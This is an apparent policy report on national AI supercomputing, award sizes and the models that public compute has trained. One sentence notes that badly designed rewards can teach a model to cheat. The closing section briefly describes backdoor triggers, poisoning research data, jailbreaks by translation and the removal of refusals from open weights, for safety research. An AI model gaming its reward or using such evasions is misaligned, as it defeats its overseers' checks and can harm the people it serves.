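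Britain probably could not have trained a model like Claude, because the calculation covers one successful run of a design that somebody has already worked out. Finding the design takes far more computing. Denain and Wu estimate that the final runs behind released models took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024. The share was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two smaller Chinese companies. The rest went on experiments, artificial training data and models that the companies never released.

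If a British team divided Isambard-AI's year in the same proportions, its final run would get between about 6 and $15 \times 10^{24}$ operations. The lower figure is close to what the Swiss team used for Apertus. (The shares measure money, and experiments tend to leave chips idle more often, so the final run might get somewhat more than this.)

Kaplan's explanation for the low totals supports the same conclusion. Better algorithms have cut the cost of a training run, but Anthropic needed a lot of computing to develop them. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports his view that compute is still perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because it is needed for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives a score.

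Anthropic has plenty of computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's capacity at the end of 2025 was equivalent to 1.19 million H100 chips, with a likely range of 840,000 to 1.7 million. The central estimate equals about 218 of Britain's Isambard-AI machines. Anthropic uses some of that capacity to serve customers rather than for research. OpenAI split its computing roughly evenly between the two in 2025, and if Anthropic did the same, it still had the equivalent of more than 100 Isambard-AIs for research.

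Data and staff also separate them. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet predicted text almost equally well after their initial training, according to 机器之心, yet their scores on Anthropic's general index of capability rose from 130 to 140.5. Kaplan attributes gains of this sort to reinforcement learning, for which Anthropic runs thousands of practice environments. A badly designed reward can teach a model to cheat, so people have to design these environments and find their faults, work that an award of GPU hours doesn't pay for.

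Careful work on data can make up for some of the gap in compute. Stanford HAI notes that Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, an open model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, matches xAI's Grok 4 on several tests with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, and credits better selection and cleaning of data. The comparison covers only those tests, though, and this approach also requires skilled people.

MiniMax may be a fairer comparison for a national machine than Anthropic. It spent $141 million on research computing in a year. At the rental prices Denain and Wu assume, $1.50 to $3 per GPU hour, that buys 47 to 94 million hours, or one to two years of Isambard-AI. A government that gave its entire machine to one team could match the computing of a small company that builds notable models. No government has proposed this for Isambard-AI, and the largest award in UKRI's 2026 call, 1.4 million hours, is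 at most 3% of what MiniMax could have bought.

### Eight awards or eight hundred

When the UK government offered 8 million GPU hours in its first mission-driven call, it could have divided them in very different ways.

| Size of each award | Number of awards | What one award could support |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million GPU hours | 8 | About a sixth of the training of Apertus |
| 200,000 GPU hours | 40 | Ten training runs like those in Geodesic's safety study |
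| 10,000 GPU hours | 800 | Thirteen retrainings of the small model Pythia-1B |

The call allowed only the first two sizes and anything between them. The 10,000-hour award is the maximum on AIRR's Gateway route.

A mission does not require large awards, though, and the number of people who get access depends more on the minimum award than on the theme. The government could have offered 800 small awards for fusion and drug discovery, or eight large ones for the best science in any field. INCITE has no chosen subjects, yet it gives most of the time on Frontier and Aurora to 75 projects a year because it selects work that needs a large machine.

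Small awards also don't guarantee that small institutions benefit. According to Allen and Taufer, the top American research universities used about three-quarters of the time on shared national systems between 2014 and 2023 and had 71% of the users. If those figures are right, the average user at a top university got only about a fifth more time than the average user elsewhere. The concentration came mostly from top universities having more users. Smaller awards would do little to bring in users from other institutions. Training, technical help and staff to write proposals might do more.

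The American government has begun to make spreading access a goal in itself. In August 2026 NSF announced $100 million for regional AI computing hubs, which state and local governments, universities, companies and charities will run in partnership. This is also steering, but toward places instead of subjects. It is too early to know whether the hubs will reach people who weren't already using national machines.

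### Who has used AIRR so far

Britain published its first evaluation of AIRR in November 2026. The consultants London Economics found that 43 universities were responsible for 414 projects, according to Salmon. That average of nearly ten projects per university suggests reasonably wide use, but one project may have used a hundred times as many hours as another. The distribution of hours would measure concentration better than the number of projects.

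London Economics judged that AIRR had enough capacity to meet demand during the period it studied, but found early signs of strain as new allocations began, particularly those for start-ups through Sovereign AI. Once AIRR is full, any extra hours for start-ups will have to come from other users.

A companion study by Technopolis, another consultancy, estimated that national programmes meet about 15% of Britain's demand for advanced computing. This is hard to reconcile with its estimate of total demand, 33 to 40 billion GPU hours a year. Fifteen per cent of the lower figure would be about 5 billion hours, roughly a hundred times what Isambard-AI can supply in a year. The percentage may describe where survey respondents get their computing rather than how much they use. Technopolis warns that the survey probably over-represented users of national facilities.

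Technopolis also tracked the use of AI across disciplines through their publications, and found the fastest growth in the arts and humanities, at more than 200% over five years. That growth probably started from a low base, and a historian's project may need very few GPUs. Still, Technopolis expects demand to be "distributed, not concentrated in a small number of domains", which weighs against limiting a call to a handful of scientific fields.

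### Free hours and a right to invest

The Sovereign AI Unit concentrates computing time more openly than AIRR's other routes do. Its *Offer Beyond Investment* says AIRR access is for "a small number of strategically significant AI companies". Applicants have to show that they matter to British capability, have a way to grow, are doing ambitious technical work and need substantial computing power. The growth requirement favours companies that would attract investors anyway.

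In June 2026 the unit doubled the AIRR time available to start-ups it supports. Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) reports more than 200 applications in three months, requesting over 67 million GPU hours in total. The average request was around 335,000 hours, and granting them all would have taken the whole of Isambard-AI for about 17 months. Because the hours are free, the total is weak evidence of what the companies would have paid for, but it shows that start-ups alone could easily fill the machine.

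Cosine, a London company founded in 2022, was one of the winners. It makes coding tools for defence firms and other customers that can't send their code to outside servers. *UK backs Cosine with GPU hours for sovereign AI push* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the company received 500,000 GPU hours and that the unit's venture arm secured an option to take part in Cosine's next funding round.

An option gives the government the right, but not the duty, to invest. If Cosine does well, the government can buy shares when the company next raises money, so taxpayers may gain from a success they helped pay for. If Cosine does badly, the government can decline to invest and lose only the computing time. The option's value depends on the share price it offers. A right to buy on the same terms as other investors is useful mainly when a company has more willing investors than it needs, while a right to buy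 at a discount is worth something in any successful funding round.

The award is fairly small. At Denain and Wu's highest rental price it is worth $1.5 million, although Cosine describes it as worth millions of pounds, and the compute hours cost the public a little over £500,000. But it is a real help to a company that has raised $8 million from investors.

Investment rights also give the government a new financial interest in who gets computing time. Once it holds shares or an option in a company, giving that company more time could raise the value of the public's stake. An official might then favour a company already in the portfolio over an unknown one with a better idea. This can be sensible for private investors, who do it routinely, but it is more of a problem when the officials are also allocating time on a national machine that university researchers depend on.

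Sovereign AI addresses some needs that computing time can't meet. It reimburses visa costs for staff recruited abroad, offers funding for datasets, and has up to £180 million for public contracts with young AI companies. A contract gives a start-up revenue after its computing hours run out. This package makes more sense than computing time alone for a government trying to create competitors, but it also gives several kinds of public support to the same few companies.

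### How other governments pick companies

India's government spread the risk differently when it chose AI developers. It invited proposals for home-grown models in 2025 and picked developers in batches, beginning with the start-up Sarvam AI. It supplies much of the computing by subsidising time in private data centres. This lets it start quickly and offer many chips, but makes it depend on the companies that own the chips.

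South Korea's science ministry set up a kind of tournament. It selected five teams in 2025 and planned to assess them at intervals, dropping the weaker ones until two were left. This approach starts with more competition than choosing a single team would, and it gives officials information they couldn't have had at the beginning. But by design, most of the support ends up going to very few developers.

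Several of the Korean teams came from large, established companies. LG, which led one of them, made four of South Korea's five notable models in 2025, according to Stanford HAI. Giving LG public compute may narrow South Korea's gap with the United States but leave Korean start-ups further behind LG.

In 2024, the European Commission's Large AI Grand Challenge awarded prize money and time on EuroHPC's machines to four smaller technology companies from different countries. This avoided adding to the advantages of the largest firms, but each winner got less computing time than a single winner would have had, a serious drawback if the aim is to compete with the leading American laboratories.

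These choices reflect different ideas of what the country lacks. South Korea already had large technology companies and wanted one or two of them to catch up with foreign leaders. The European competition sought firms with good ideas but little computing. A government can reasonably want either, but it should judge the results against the goal it had.

### Who controls the Genesis machines

The American government is getting some of its newest machines through partnerships with the companies that supply them. ALCF's *Genesis Mission* describes Solstice and Equinox as joint projects of the Department of Energy, Argonne, NVIDIA and Oracle. Both were still in early development. Lockwood lists Solstice and Oak Ridge's Lux as systems built on Oracle's cloud technology.

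ALCF doesn't explain how the partners will divide the hours. When the department announced its partnership on Lux in October 2025, an official told Reuters that the government would host the machines, the companies would provide the equipment and capital, and both sides would share the computing power. If the same terms apply to Solstice, private customers will use part of a machine with a Genesis name.

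Solstice might still be a good deal for researchers if Oracle keeps some of its chips. The Department of Energy announced the system with 100,000 NVIDIA chips. If Oracle kept half, to pick a figure for illustration, the other 50,000 would be about nine times as many as Isambard-AI has, and the department would have avoided much of the cost of buying them. In return, Oracle would get space and electricity at a national laboratory, both of which are hard to find for a large data centre.

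Several contract terms would show who controls such a machine in practice, including who runs the scheduler, whose jobs give way when the machine is full, and what happens to the hardware when the agreement ends. The choice of hours also matters, because a fixed share is worth less if the company can leave researchers with the times when its customers don't need the chips. The department publishes the maximum share for each programme on Frontier and Aurora. Publishing the same for Solstice would let outsiders check how much of it is public compute.

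Lockwood writes that proposals for the 2026 Genesis grants essentially had to include an industry partner, with a legally binding letter of commitment, whereas earlier programmes had accepted a letter of support. He finds it unclear what the companies gain. A large laboratory with existing partners can meet this requirement more easily than a small university, so it probably adds to concentration among researchers.

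All this gives some support to AI Now's old worry that public computing would strengthen its suppliers. The worry applies most strongly to chips. Stanford HAI estimates that NVIDIA's products provide over 60% of the world's AI computing capacity, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures almost all the leading AI chips, including NVIDIA's. Isambard-AI, Solstice and Equinox all use NVIDIA chips, but the Department of Energy is giving at least some business to AMD, a smaller rival, whose chips are used in Lux. A government worried about concentration can buy from smaller suppliers, though researchers may then have to adapt their software.

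### Rich countries and poor ones

Most of the world's AI computing is in the United States. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that the country hosts 75% of the capacity in its dataset, with China second. Model development is similarly concentrated. In 2025, American developers released 50 notable models, Chinese developers released 30, and South Korean developers released five. Britain, France, Canada and Hong Kong had one each.

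Britain has little of the world's AI computing capacity, even though it's a rich country with a large machine. Stanford HAI estimates world capacity at the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s, and Britain's Isambard-AI has about 1/3,100 of that. A successful British or Korean programme would spread capability beyond the two leading countries, but only to others that can afford to spend hundreds of millions of pounds on a computer.

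Most poorer countries have no such machine. A United Nations advisory body wrote in 2024 that none of the world's top 100 computing clusters capable of training large AI models was in a developing country. Researchers there have to use another country's machines, and national missions tend to make that harder. INCITE ignores applicants' citizenship, so a scientist abroad can win time on Frontier. UKRI's AI calls, by contrast, require applicants to be based in Britain, and Sovereign AI requires companies to do research there. A government that describes its computer as a source of national advantage will find it hard to justify giving foreign teams time on it.

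INCITE's openness helps poorer countries less than it might seem, because applicants must show that their software already runs well on a very large machine, which is difficult without prior access to one. A scheme for poorer countries would need to offer small trial awards and technical help as well as the right to apply.

The International Computation and AI Network tries to give researchers in poorer countries computing, data and expertise for projects of public benefit. Switzerland launched it with partners at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2024, and it brings together supercomputing centres, universities and groups such as Data Science Africa. The network has no supercomputer of its own. Its members contribute time on machines such as Alps, the Swiss computer on which researchers trained Apertus, so each project has to compete with those machines' existing users for time.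 The network began with pilot projects, which can show that sharing works but are far too small to change the distribution of computing between countries.

The United Nations has larger ambitions, but so far they are mostly plans. Its advisory body proposed a global fund for AI in 2024, and in 2025 the secretary-general set out options for a voluntary fund of $1 billion to $3 billion to pay for computing, skills and data. The fund would provide no computing until governments and companies paid into it. If a $1 billion fund spent everything on GPUs at $3 an hour, it would buy about 330 million hours, or seven years of Isambard-AI. That would be a huge change for researchers who now have almost nothing, but it would do little to narrow the gap with the leading companies. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI alone has committed about $50 billion to computing in 2026.

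Poor countries may gain more from access to trained models than from access to computing hardware. A researcher with a few GPUs can adapt an open-weight model that took millions of GPU-hours to train. A large award of compute in a rich country can therefore spread capability abroad if the winner has to publish the model, but not if the winner keeps it private.

### Can a few large awards create competitors?

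Advocates of large awards argue that dividing public compute into hundreds of small awards leaves the leading companies unchallenged. Eight hundred researchers with 10,000 hours each can do good science, but none of them can train a competitive model. If eight teams get a million hours each and one becomes a serious rival to OpenAI or Google, the award will have made the industry less concentrated, even though it concentrated time on the public machine.

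Smaller developers might catch up with the leaders by finding more efficient methods. Epoch AI gives the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose researchers invented ways to train and run models more cheaply. A shortage of computing can push a team towards risky ideas that a leader has less reason to try, because a failed experiment costs more on a larger scale. Followers can also avoid some of the leaders' mistakes, read published papers, and learn from a rival's product that something is possible.

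But a company needs computing to test its own ideas, and Epoch AI notes that the leaders have more of it for both experiments and final training runs. If followers could skip most experiments, they would presumably spend a larger share of their research computing on final runs. MiniMax fits that pattern and Z.ai doesn't, so Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive.

MiniMax is also an imperfect example for public policy. Anthropic has accused it of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models. If catching up depends on copying the leader's output, free GPU hours won't be enough, and a government may not want to pay for the copying.

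The British awards also seem too small to produce a general rival to Claude or GPT unless private investors then add far more money than the government did. A million GPU hours is about 2% of Isambard-AI's annual capacity, and Anthropic could supply as many in less than an hour. An award of that size could still help a company dominate a specialised market, such as coding tools for old defence software.

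If public compute has created a new competitor, that company should be training models on computing it pays for itself two or three years after the public hours run out. It should have customers who would otherwise have used one of the leading companies' models, and it should still be independent, because a start-up that Google buys adds to concentration. Winning further public awards would be weak evidence that it can compete, since a company can get good at applying for them.

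Even a company that passes all these tests might have succeeded without help. Sovereign AI chooses applicants who already have a way to grow, so its winners should do better than the average start-up even if the computing makes no difference. The fairest comparison would be with companies that only just missed out, and with over 200 applications, there should be some that assessors rated almost the same as the winners. If the unit keeps its scores and follows both groups for five years, researchers could compare how many survive, what they build and how much private money they raise.

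The small number of winners limits what such a study could find. If four of twenty winners became serious competitors and only two of twenty near misses did, chance could easily explain the difference. But the advocates could be right even if most awards fail, because a single new company on the scale of DeepSeek might justify the whole programme. Judging whether public hours created that company would take a detailed history of what it could afford before the award, what it trained with the hours, and whether investors came in because of the result.

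The comparison should also include the researchers who lost computing time. A new competitor would be close to a pure gain if the start-ups' hours came from spare capacity. But if those hours came from university projects, the gain would have to be weighed against what the projects might have produced, including students who would have learned to train models and perhaps founded companies of their own.

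## Which models public compute has produced

Teams have used public supercomputers to train four main kinds of AI model: models of physical or biological systems, language models for a particular country, open models that other researchers can study in detail, and commercial models. The purpose of a computing award often influences the model. The language model Apertus, for example, can translate Romansh, a Swiss language with about 60,000 speakers that few companies would have prioritized. But the size and length of the award, the chips and the available data have shaped these models at least as much.

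### What an award can train

The usual estimate of six operations per parameter for each token gives the number of training tokens $D$ that $H$ GPU hours can pay for in a model with $N$ parameters:

$$D = \frac{1.4 \times 10^{18} \times H}{6N}$$

A million GPU-hours would be enough to train an 8-billion-parameter model on about 30 trillion tokens, or 23 trillion at the slower rate the Apertus team measured. Meta trained a model of that size on 15 trillion tokens in 2024, so a team with one large British award could train a good small model if it already had the data and a tested design. An AIRR Gateway award of 10,000 GPU-hours would cover only about 290 billion tokens for the same model, or 2.3 trillion for a model with a billion parameters.

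A team can also spend the hours on a larger model and less text. In 2022 DeepMind researchers found that, for a fixed number of operations, a model predicts text best with roughly 20 training tokens per parameter. A million hours would then suit a model of about 108 billion parameters, and 10,000 hours one of 11 billion. Developers now usually train smaller models on more data than this, because smaller models are cheaper to run.

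Here is the same sum for five of the models in this section.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated hours on Isambard-AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fugaku-LLM (2024) | 13 billion | 380 billion | 21,000 |
| Olmo 3 7B (2025) | 7 billion | 6.1 trillion | 180,000 |
| BLOOM (2022) | 176 billion | 366 billion | 280,000 |
| Apertus 70B (2025) | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 4.5 million |
| Pleiades 2, as its host describes it | 100 billion | 80 trillion | 34 million |

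These are minimums. Apertus actually took about 6 million hours, and its developers estimate that a repeat would need 4,096 chips for 90 days, or 8.8 million hours, including overheads. Experiments and the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant take additional hours.

### Models for science

Argonne has been working on AuroraGPT, a language model for scientists, since 2023. An AI weather model gives a more concrete idea of what its supercomputer, Aurora, can train. *AERIS* (2025) reports that this model made more accurate forecasts than ECMWF's main system, which runs many simulations from slightly different starting points. But Google DeepMind had already beaten the same system in December 2024 with GenCast, which took five days to train on 32 of Google's own chips. A very large public machine is useful for testing very large weather models, but it doesn't seem to be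 necessary for good forecasts.

The other Aurora project trained language models called Mula. They use a "mixture of experts" design, in which only a few parts of the model process each token, so a model can have many parameters without needing much more computing. The largest has 220 billion parameters, of which about 10 billion are active at a time. *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models* (2026) reports that training kept about 90% of its efficiency when the team scaled up from 192 to 6,144 of Aurora's Intel GPUs. This result is encouraging for anyone training models on Intel chips, but it is little evidence of whether Mula is useful to scientists.

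The Genesis programme has given Argonne a broader job, leading a model consortium called ModCon. Argonne National Laboratory says the consortium will build "self-improving AI models" with the energy department's data and facilities. In an April briefing, ModCon (2026) promised its model teams shared workflows, leaderboards and help with turning raw scientific data into training data. One of its four core teams manages partnerships and intellectual property. An early project listed in Argonne National Laboratory's *ModCon* uses AI to adapt scientific software. Much of this is shared infrastructure for building models, which fits the argument that governments are better at coordinating research than at picking its subjects. The attention to intellectual property also suggests that industrial partners may want to keep some results private.

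Smaller scientific models have produced clearer results. Researchers in Manchester and London trained more than 600 models on financial data from 94 countries, using 50,000 GPU hours on Isambard-AI, or about 80 per model. The University of Bristol reports that these models forecast better than general-purpose ones that developers had promoted as able to predict anything from heartbeats to house prices. This is one of Isambard-AI's best examples of specialised models beating general ones, but it falls outside the missions because finance isn't among the fields in Britain's themed calls.

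Another Manchester team adapted NVIDIA's existing weather and climate system, Earth-2, to predict British air pollution at a resolution of 2 to 3 kilometres instead of 50. That took two days on eight GPUs, or 384 GPU hours, less than 4% of a Gateway award. In the United States, NSF describes a NAIRR project that trained a model to identify crop pests from more than 134 million captioned images. In both projects, the data was probably the team's most valuable resource.

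### Models for a country's languages

A group of Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus in September 2025 in two sizes, 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They wanted a model that would work in many languages and respect the wishes of people who own online text. The training data covers 1,811 languages and is about 40% non-English. It excludes websites whose owners had opted out of AI crawling. The team also applied the owners' January 2025 preferences to older copies of the web, which excluded pages copied before their owners opted out.

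The team also tried to stop the model from reproducing its training text word for word. It used a training method called Goldfish, which skips some tokens when scoring the model's predictions, so that the model is never trained to predict every token in a passage. To test this, the researchers planted extracts from old books in the training data, some of them 128 times. *Apertus* reports that the models reproduced these no better than extracts that were not in the training data. The exceptions were 22 of 10,672 test passages, all from famous works such as Shakespeare's plays and the Bible. The web has many slightly different copies of these works, so Goldfish could skip a word in one copy but score it in another.

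Apertus translated between German and six varieties of Romansh better than Llama 3.3, Meta's model of the same size. Both models translated much better out of Romansh than into it. Llama has open weights, so this comparison doesn't show that Apertus was better than the best paid services.

On general ability Apertus was well behind. Its developers call it the leading "fully open" model, meaning one whose data and code are public as well as its weights, and few developers publish all three. By September 2025 the best commercial models had been able to work through hard problems step by step for about a year, and the Apertus team listed that kind of training as future work. More hours alone wouldn't have fixed this. DeepSeek's V3, from December 2024, was much stronger at mathematics and programming, and its final training took about 2.8 million GPU hours, less than half of what Apertus used.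 (DeepSeek's earlier experiments are not in that total.)

In *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps*, Coles, Schuppli and colleagues (2026) describe carrying out this training run on a machine built for many sciences. At its largest, the run used 4,096 of the 10,752 chips in the main section of Alps. The centre temporarily reassigned nodes from other uses to meet release deadlines. Preparing the text slowed the shared storage for everyone, and when researchers checked websites' preferences in bulk, internet providers mistook the traffic for an attack. Coles and colleagues don't say how much time other scientists lost.

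Japan's Fugaku-LLM had a similar purpose but was trained on much less suitable hardware. A team including Fujitsu and the research institute RIKEN trained it on Fugaku, which has ordinary processors instead of GPUs, according to The Decoder's *Fugaku-LLM is an open source language model optimized for Japanese*. Tokyo Tech, one of the partners, says the run used 13,824 nodes and about 60% of the text was Japanese. By the estimate in the table, the same training would take around 21,000 GPU hours on Isambard-AI, about as much as one of AIRR's small Rapid Access awards.

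The Next Platform's *Japan Gets An LLM Compliments Of Fujitsu And RIKEN* (2024) notes that those nodes were 8.7% of Fugaku and suggests that the whole machine could have trained a 150-billion-parameter model on 4.37 trillion tokens. Because both the parameters and the tokens would be 11.5 times as many, training would take about 130 times as many operations. Even the whole machine would need 11.5 times as long as the original run.

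The Fugaku team claimed to have made the best open model developed in Japan. The team trained its model from scratch, while most Japanese companies had taken a foreign open model and continued its training on Japanese text. Tokyo Tech argues that training from scratch is better for transparency and safety, because the developers know everything the model was trained on. But the Fugaku model was trained on far less text than an 8-billion-parameter model Meta had released a month earlier, which used about 40 times as much.

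Britain's equivalent, UK-LLM, seems to be using both methods. The University of Bristol says the project, led from University College London, is building models from scratch for Welsh, Irish, Scottish Gaelic and Cornish, and has used more than half a million GPU hours. But according to Bangor University's *Reaching Across the Isles*, its Welsh models began as two NVIDIA models, which the team trained further on Welsh text. There wasn't enough Welsh text, so the team used two other AI models, one American and one Chinese, to translate more than 30 million entries from English. A model trained on machine translations may pick up mistakes in them, and it will mostly learn about subjects that people first wrote about in English.

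### Models built for study

In 2021 the most famous large language model was OpenAI's GPT-3, which outsiders could use only through the company's interface. More than a thousand volunteers, organised by the AI company Hugging Face, set out to build an open model of the same size, and France gave them time on its public supercomputer Jean Zay. The team planned for a million GPU hours in "What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?" and kept close to that budget. *BLOOM* (2022) reports that training took 1,082,990 GPU hours on 384 chips over three and a half months.

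The volunteers chose 46 human languages, including many that other developers had ignored, but they could use only the text they found. Niger-Congo languages, which include Swahili and Yoruba, supplied 0.4 gigabytes, compared with more than 1,300 for the Indo-European and Sino-Tibetan families. Awarding public compute for work on African languages won't increase the amount of text available in them.

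The budget also limited the team to comparing designs on models of up to 6.7 billion parameters. They acknowledged doubts about whether some of the results would hold for a much larger model. The team also ruled out a mixture of experts because there was little software for training one on GPUs.

Matching GPT-3's size turned out to be an inefficient use of compute, because BLOOM was trained on only about two tokens per parameter. In March 2022, just after BLOOM's training began, DeepMind published its finding that about 20 tokens per parameter works best for a fixed amount of compute. With the same number of operations, the BLOOM team could have trained a model a third of the size on three times as much text. Meta followed roughly that recipe for its LLaMA models in February 2023, and by then ChatGPT had given the public a much better assistant. BLOOM was still valuable to researchers because,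 unlike with GPT-3, they could study its training data.

The most thorough successor is the OLMo series from the Allen Institute for AI. *OLMo* (2024) credits LUMI, a public machine in Finland with AMD chips, for part of the experimental work. A year later the institute released models of up to 32 billion parameters with their code, data, training logs and checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes them as competitive with open-weight models of similar size from Alibaba, Google and Meta. The gap with companies' models had narrowed a lot since BLOOM, at least among models small enough for a university to run.

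The institute used a cluster of NVIDIA's H100 chips for its next series, according to *Olmo 3* (2025). A public machine had helped to start the series, but the institute didn't stay dependent on it. The 7-billion-parameter version would have taken about 180,000 GPU hours on Isambard-AI, less than the smallest award in Britain's first mission-driven call. National programmes could therefore easily provide enough compute for open models for study, but none of the subjects in that call was an obvious fit for such a proposal.

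### Models built for sale

Cosine plans to use the 500,000 GPU hours it was awarded on a coding model called Lumen Sovereign. Cosine's *Building Lumen Sovereign* (2026) allots about a third of the compute to software engineering and the rest to other work in regulated industries, such as investigating suspected money laundering. In *The Sovereign Frontier Model*, Cosine expects the model to have a trillion parameters, with 49.2 billion active at a time. Cosine's partners are due to get early access at the end of 2026, and the commercial launch is planned for early 2027.

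The award is too small to train a trillion-parameter model from scratch. Even if only the active parameters are counted, 500,000 hours is enough to train on at most 2.4 trillion tokens. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, used 15.5 trillion tokens to train Kimi K2, which is also a trillion-parameter model. Cosine's solution is to "upcycle" a smaller mixture-of-experts model by adding parameters and continuing its training.

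Upcycling normally starts from an already trained model, but Tech.eu's *Cosine secures industry backing for Britain's first sovereign frontier model* (2026) reports that Lumen Sovereign will not be an adaptation of an existing open-source one. Cosine could first train a smaller model itself and then upcycle it, but that would also use compute hours. The company hasn't named its starting point. Cosine's *lumen-outpost-2026-04-27* states that the company's previous model, from April 2026, is Kimi K2.6 with extra training. Lumen Sovereign probably has a different base, since Kimi already has a trillion parameters and Cosine plans to enlarge a model to reach that size.

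The original model matters to defence customers. If somebody planted a hidden trigger in it, further training in Bristol might not remove the trigger.

The risk of losing access to American models is a good argument for having such a model, even if it is weaker than the best of them. In June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two most powerful models, and Anthropic switched them off for everyone. Hazell (2026), who works for the centre that runs Isambard-AI, calls this "the entire case for sovereign AI in a single event" in *UK Sovereign AI*. But the shutdown is a stronger argument for owning hardware and a copy of the weights than for training a new model, because a British company could also protect itself by running an open-weight model on its own computers, as Cosine's customers can already do with the Kimi version.

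Prima Mente, a start-up with offices in London and San Francisco, builds models that look for signs of brain disease in blood samples. It trained its first series, Pleiades 1, on about 1.9 trillion tokens representing chemical marks on DNA. According to Nebius's *Scaling Pleiades*, Prima Mente used Nebius's commercial cloud to scale up to the largest version, which had 7 billion parameters. The University of Bristol writes that Pleiades 1 can already diagnose Alzheimer's from a blood test. To be useful to doctors, it would have to outperform the blood tests that regulators have already cleared, in patients whose samples were not used to develop it.

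Sovereign AI gave Prima Mente a million GPU-hours on Isambard-AI for Pleiades 2. Bristol describes a 100-billion-parameter model trained on 80 trillion tokens. If every parameter were used for every token, training would take about 34 million GPU-hours, or the entire machine for nearly three-quarters of a year. The training would fit within the award only if about 3 billion parameters were active at a time. Otherwise, the 80 trillion may be the size of the company's data collection, or part of the training may have happened elsewhere. Nebius says that Prima Mente also plans to pass 100 billion parameters on Nebius's cloud, so it's hard to say how much of the final model will come from public compute.

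### Deadlines, data and licences

Several of these teams started from someone else's model, which the time limits on awards encourage. The first mission-driven call allowed six months. A million chip-hours is enough to run about 230 chips continuously for that long, which is sufficient for a serious training run. But six months is short for a team that also has to collect data, compare designs and test the result. BLOOM's main run took three and a half months, and that was possible only because volunteers had spent most of a year preparing. Adapting a finished model is faster and much less likely to leave a team without a usable result.

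EuroHPC's awards can be larger but just as brief. EuroHPC JU's *PRISM*, a project to train protein models, received 540,000 node hours on a machine in Barcelona for six months from April 2025. With four GPUs to a node, that is over 2 million GPU hours, or nearly 500 chips running continuously. A team with so little time needs its data and software ready on the first day, which favours groups that have done this before.

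A project can also run out of data before it runs out of computing hours. The French company Pleias trained its models on the Jean Zay supercomputer using only text that anyone may legally reuse. GENCI (2025), the agency that owns the machine, says the collection has about 2 trillion tokens and calls it the largest public one ever assembled. A team training an 8-billion-parameter model for a million GPU hours would go through the collection about fifteen times, and each repeat improves the model less. A government that wants a large model trained only on legally reusable text may need to pay for digitising archives before it pays for more chips.

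Training on chips other than NVIDIA's is easier now than it was for Fugaku-LLM. Teams have trained large models on AMD chips in Finland and Intel chips in Illinois. But most AI software is written for NVIDIA's chips first, so a team with a short award of time on other chips may spend much of it on engineering. The Apertus team used NVIDIA chips and still needed specialists from the computing centre, NVIDIA and HPE, which built the machine, to fix faults in drivers, storage and the network.

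Rules on publication have a more direct effect on what the public gets back. When the UK government scored applications to its first mission-driven call, open release was not one of the criteria. Two teams could therefore each win a million hours for the same purpose, even if one published everything and the other kept its model secret. INCITE distinguishes more sharply by charging companies the full cost of proprietary work.

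Requiring every winner to publish would probably deter companies like Cosine from applying. It could also be a mistake for models trained on patients' records, because models can sometimes reveal their training data. A milder option would be to ask applicants what they will release and count the answer when scoring their bids. Applicants who planned to release little would then need a stronger case on other grounds.

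### What safety researchers can use

Safety researchers can study Apertus, BLOOM and the OLMo models in ways they can't study a commercial model, because they have the training data and checkpoints. If they find an unwanted behaviour, they can look for the documents that caused it and see when it first appeared. The Apertus team also put synthetic material into the training data for research on poisoning and memorisation, then published that material. This is useful because the main experiment by Souly and colleagues stopped at 13 billion parameters, and the largest Apertus model is more than five times that size.

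National-language models are good for testing whether safety training works outside English. It often doesn't, and people have got around models' refusals by translating harmful requests into less common languages. Apertus had roughly similar rates of harmful answers across twelve languages, including Arabic, Bengali and Thai. Scientific models are less relevant to this research, since a weather model has no refusals to test. Commercial models are the least useful unless the developer shares the weights. Sovereign AI could require companies to let the AI Security Institute examine any model they train on free compute hours, which would be a small burden and wouldn't expose their secrets to competitors.

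Open release also helps people who want to cause harm. Anyone with the weights can train away a model's refusals, and the developer can't withdraw the copies. The Apertus team accepted this and chose to leave defending against determined attempts to trick the model to whoever runs it. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests and tricks, the 70-billion-parameter version gave harmful answers 32% of the time, compared with 39% for Llama 3.3 and 11% for a similar-sized model from Alibaba.

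How much danger a public model adds depends on which other models are available. Someone who wanted help with a cyber-attack in September 2025 would have chosen a stronger open-weight model than Apertus, so withholding Apertus would hardly have slowed them down. The risk is greater where a public model is better than the alternatives. For example, a model that writes unusually well in a small language could help someone produce large amounts of propaganda in that language. The Apertus team tested for this by hand, along with chemical and biological threats, and found nothing that it thought justified delaying the release.

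Biology is more worrying, because a specialised public model could be the best in the world at something dangerous. For these models, the safest time to act is before training. *Deep Ignorance* removed text about biological threats from the training data of a 6.9-billion-parameter language model, and the model then resisted extensive attempts to teach it the missing knowledge. Filtering is only a partial defence, because the model could still use dangerous information supplied in a question. But a government that provides the computing can insist on filtering, because it approves the project before training starts.
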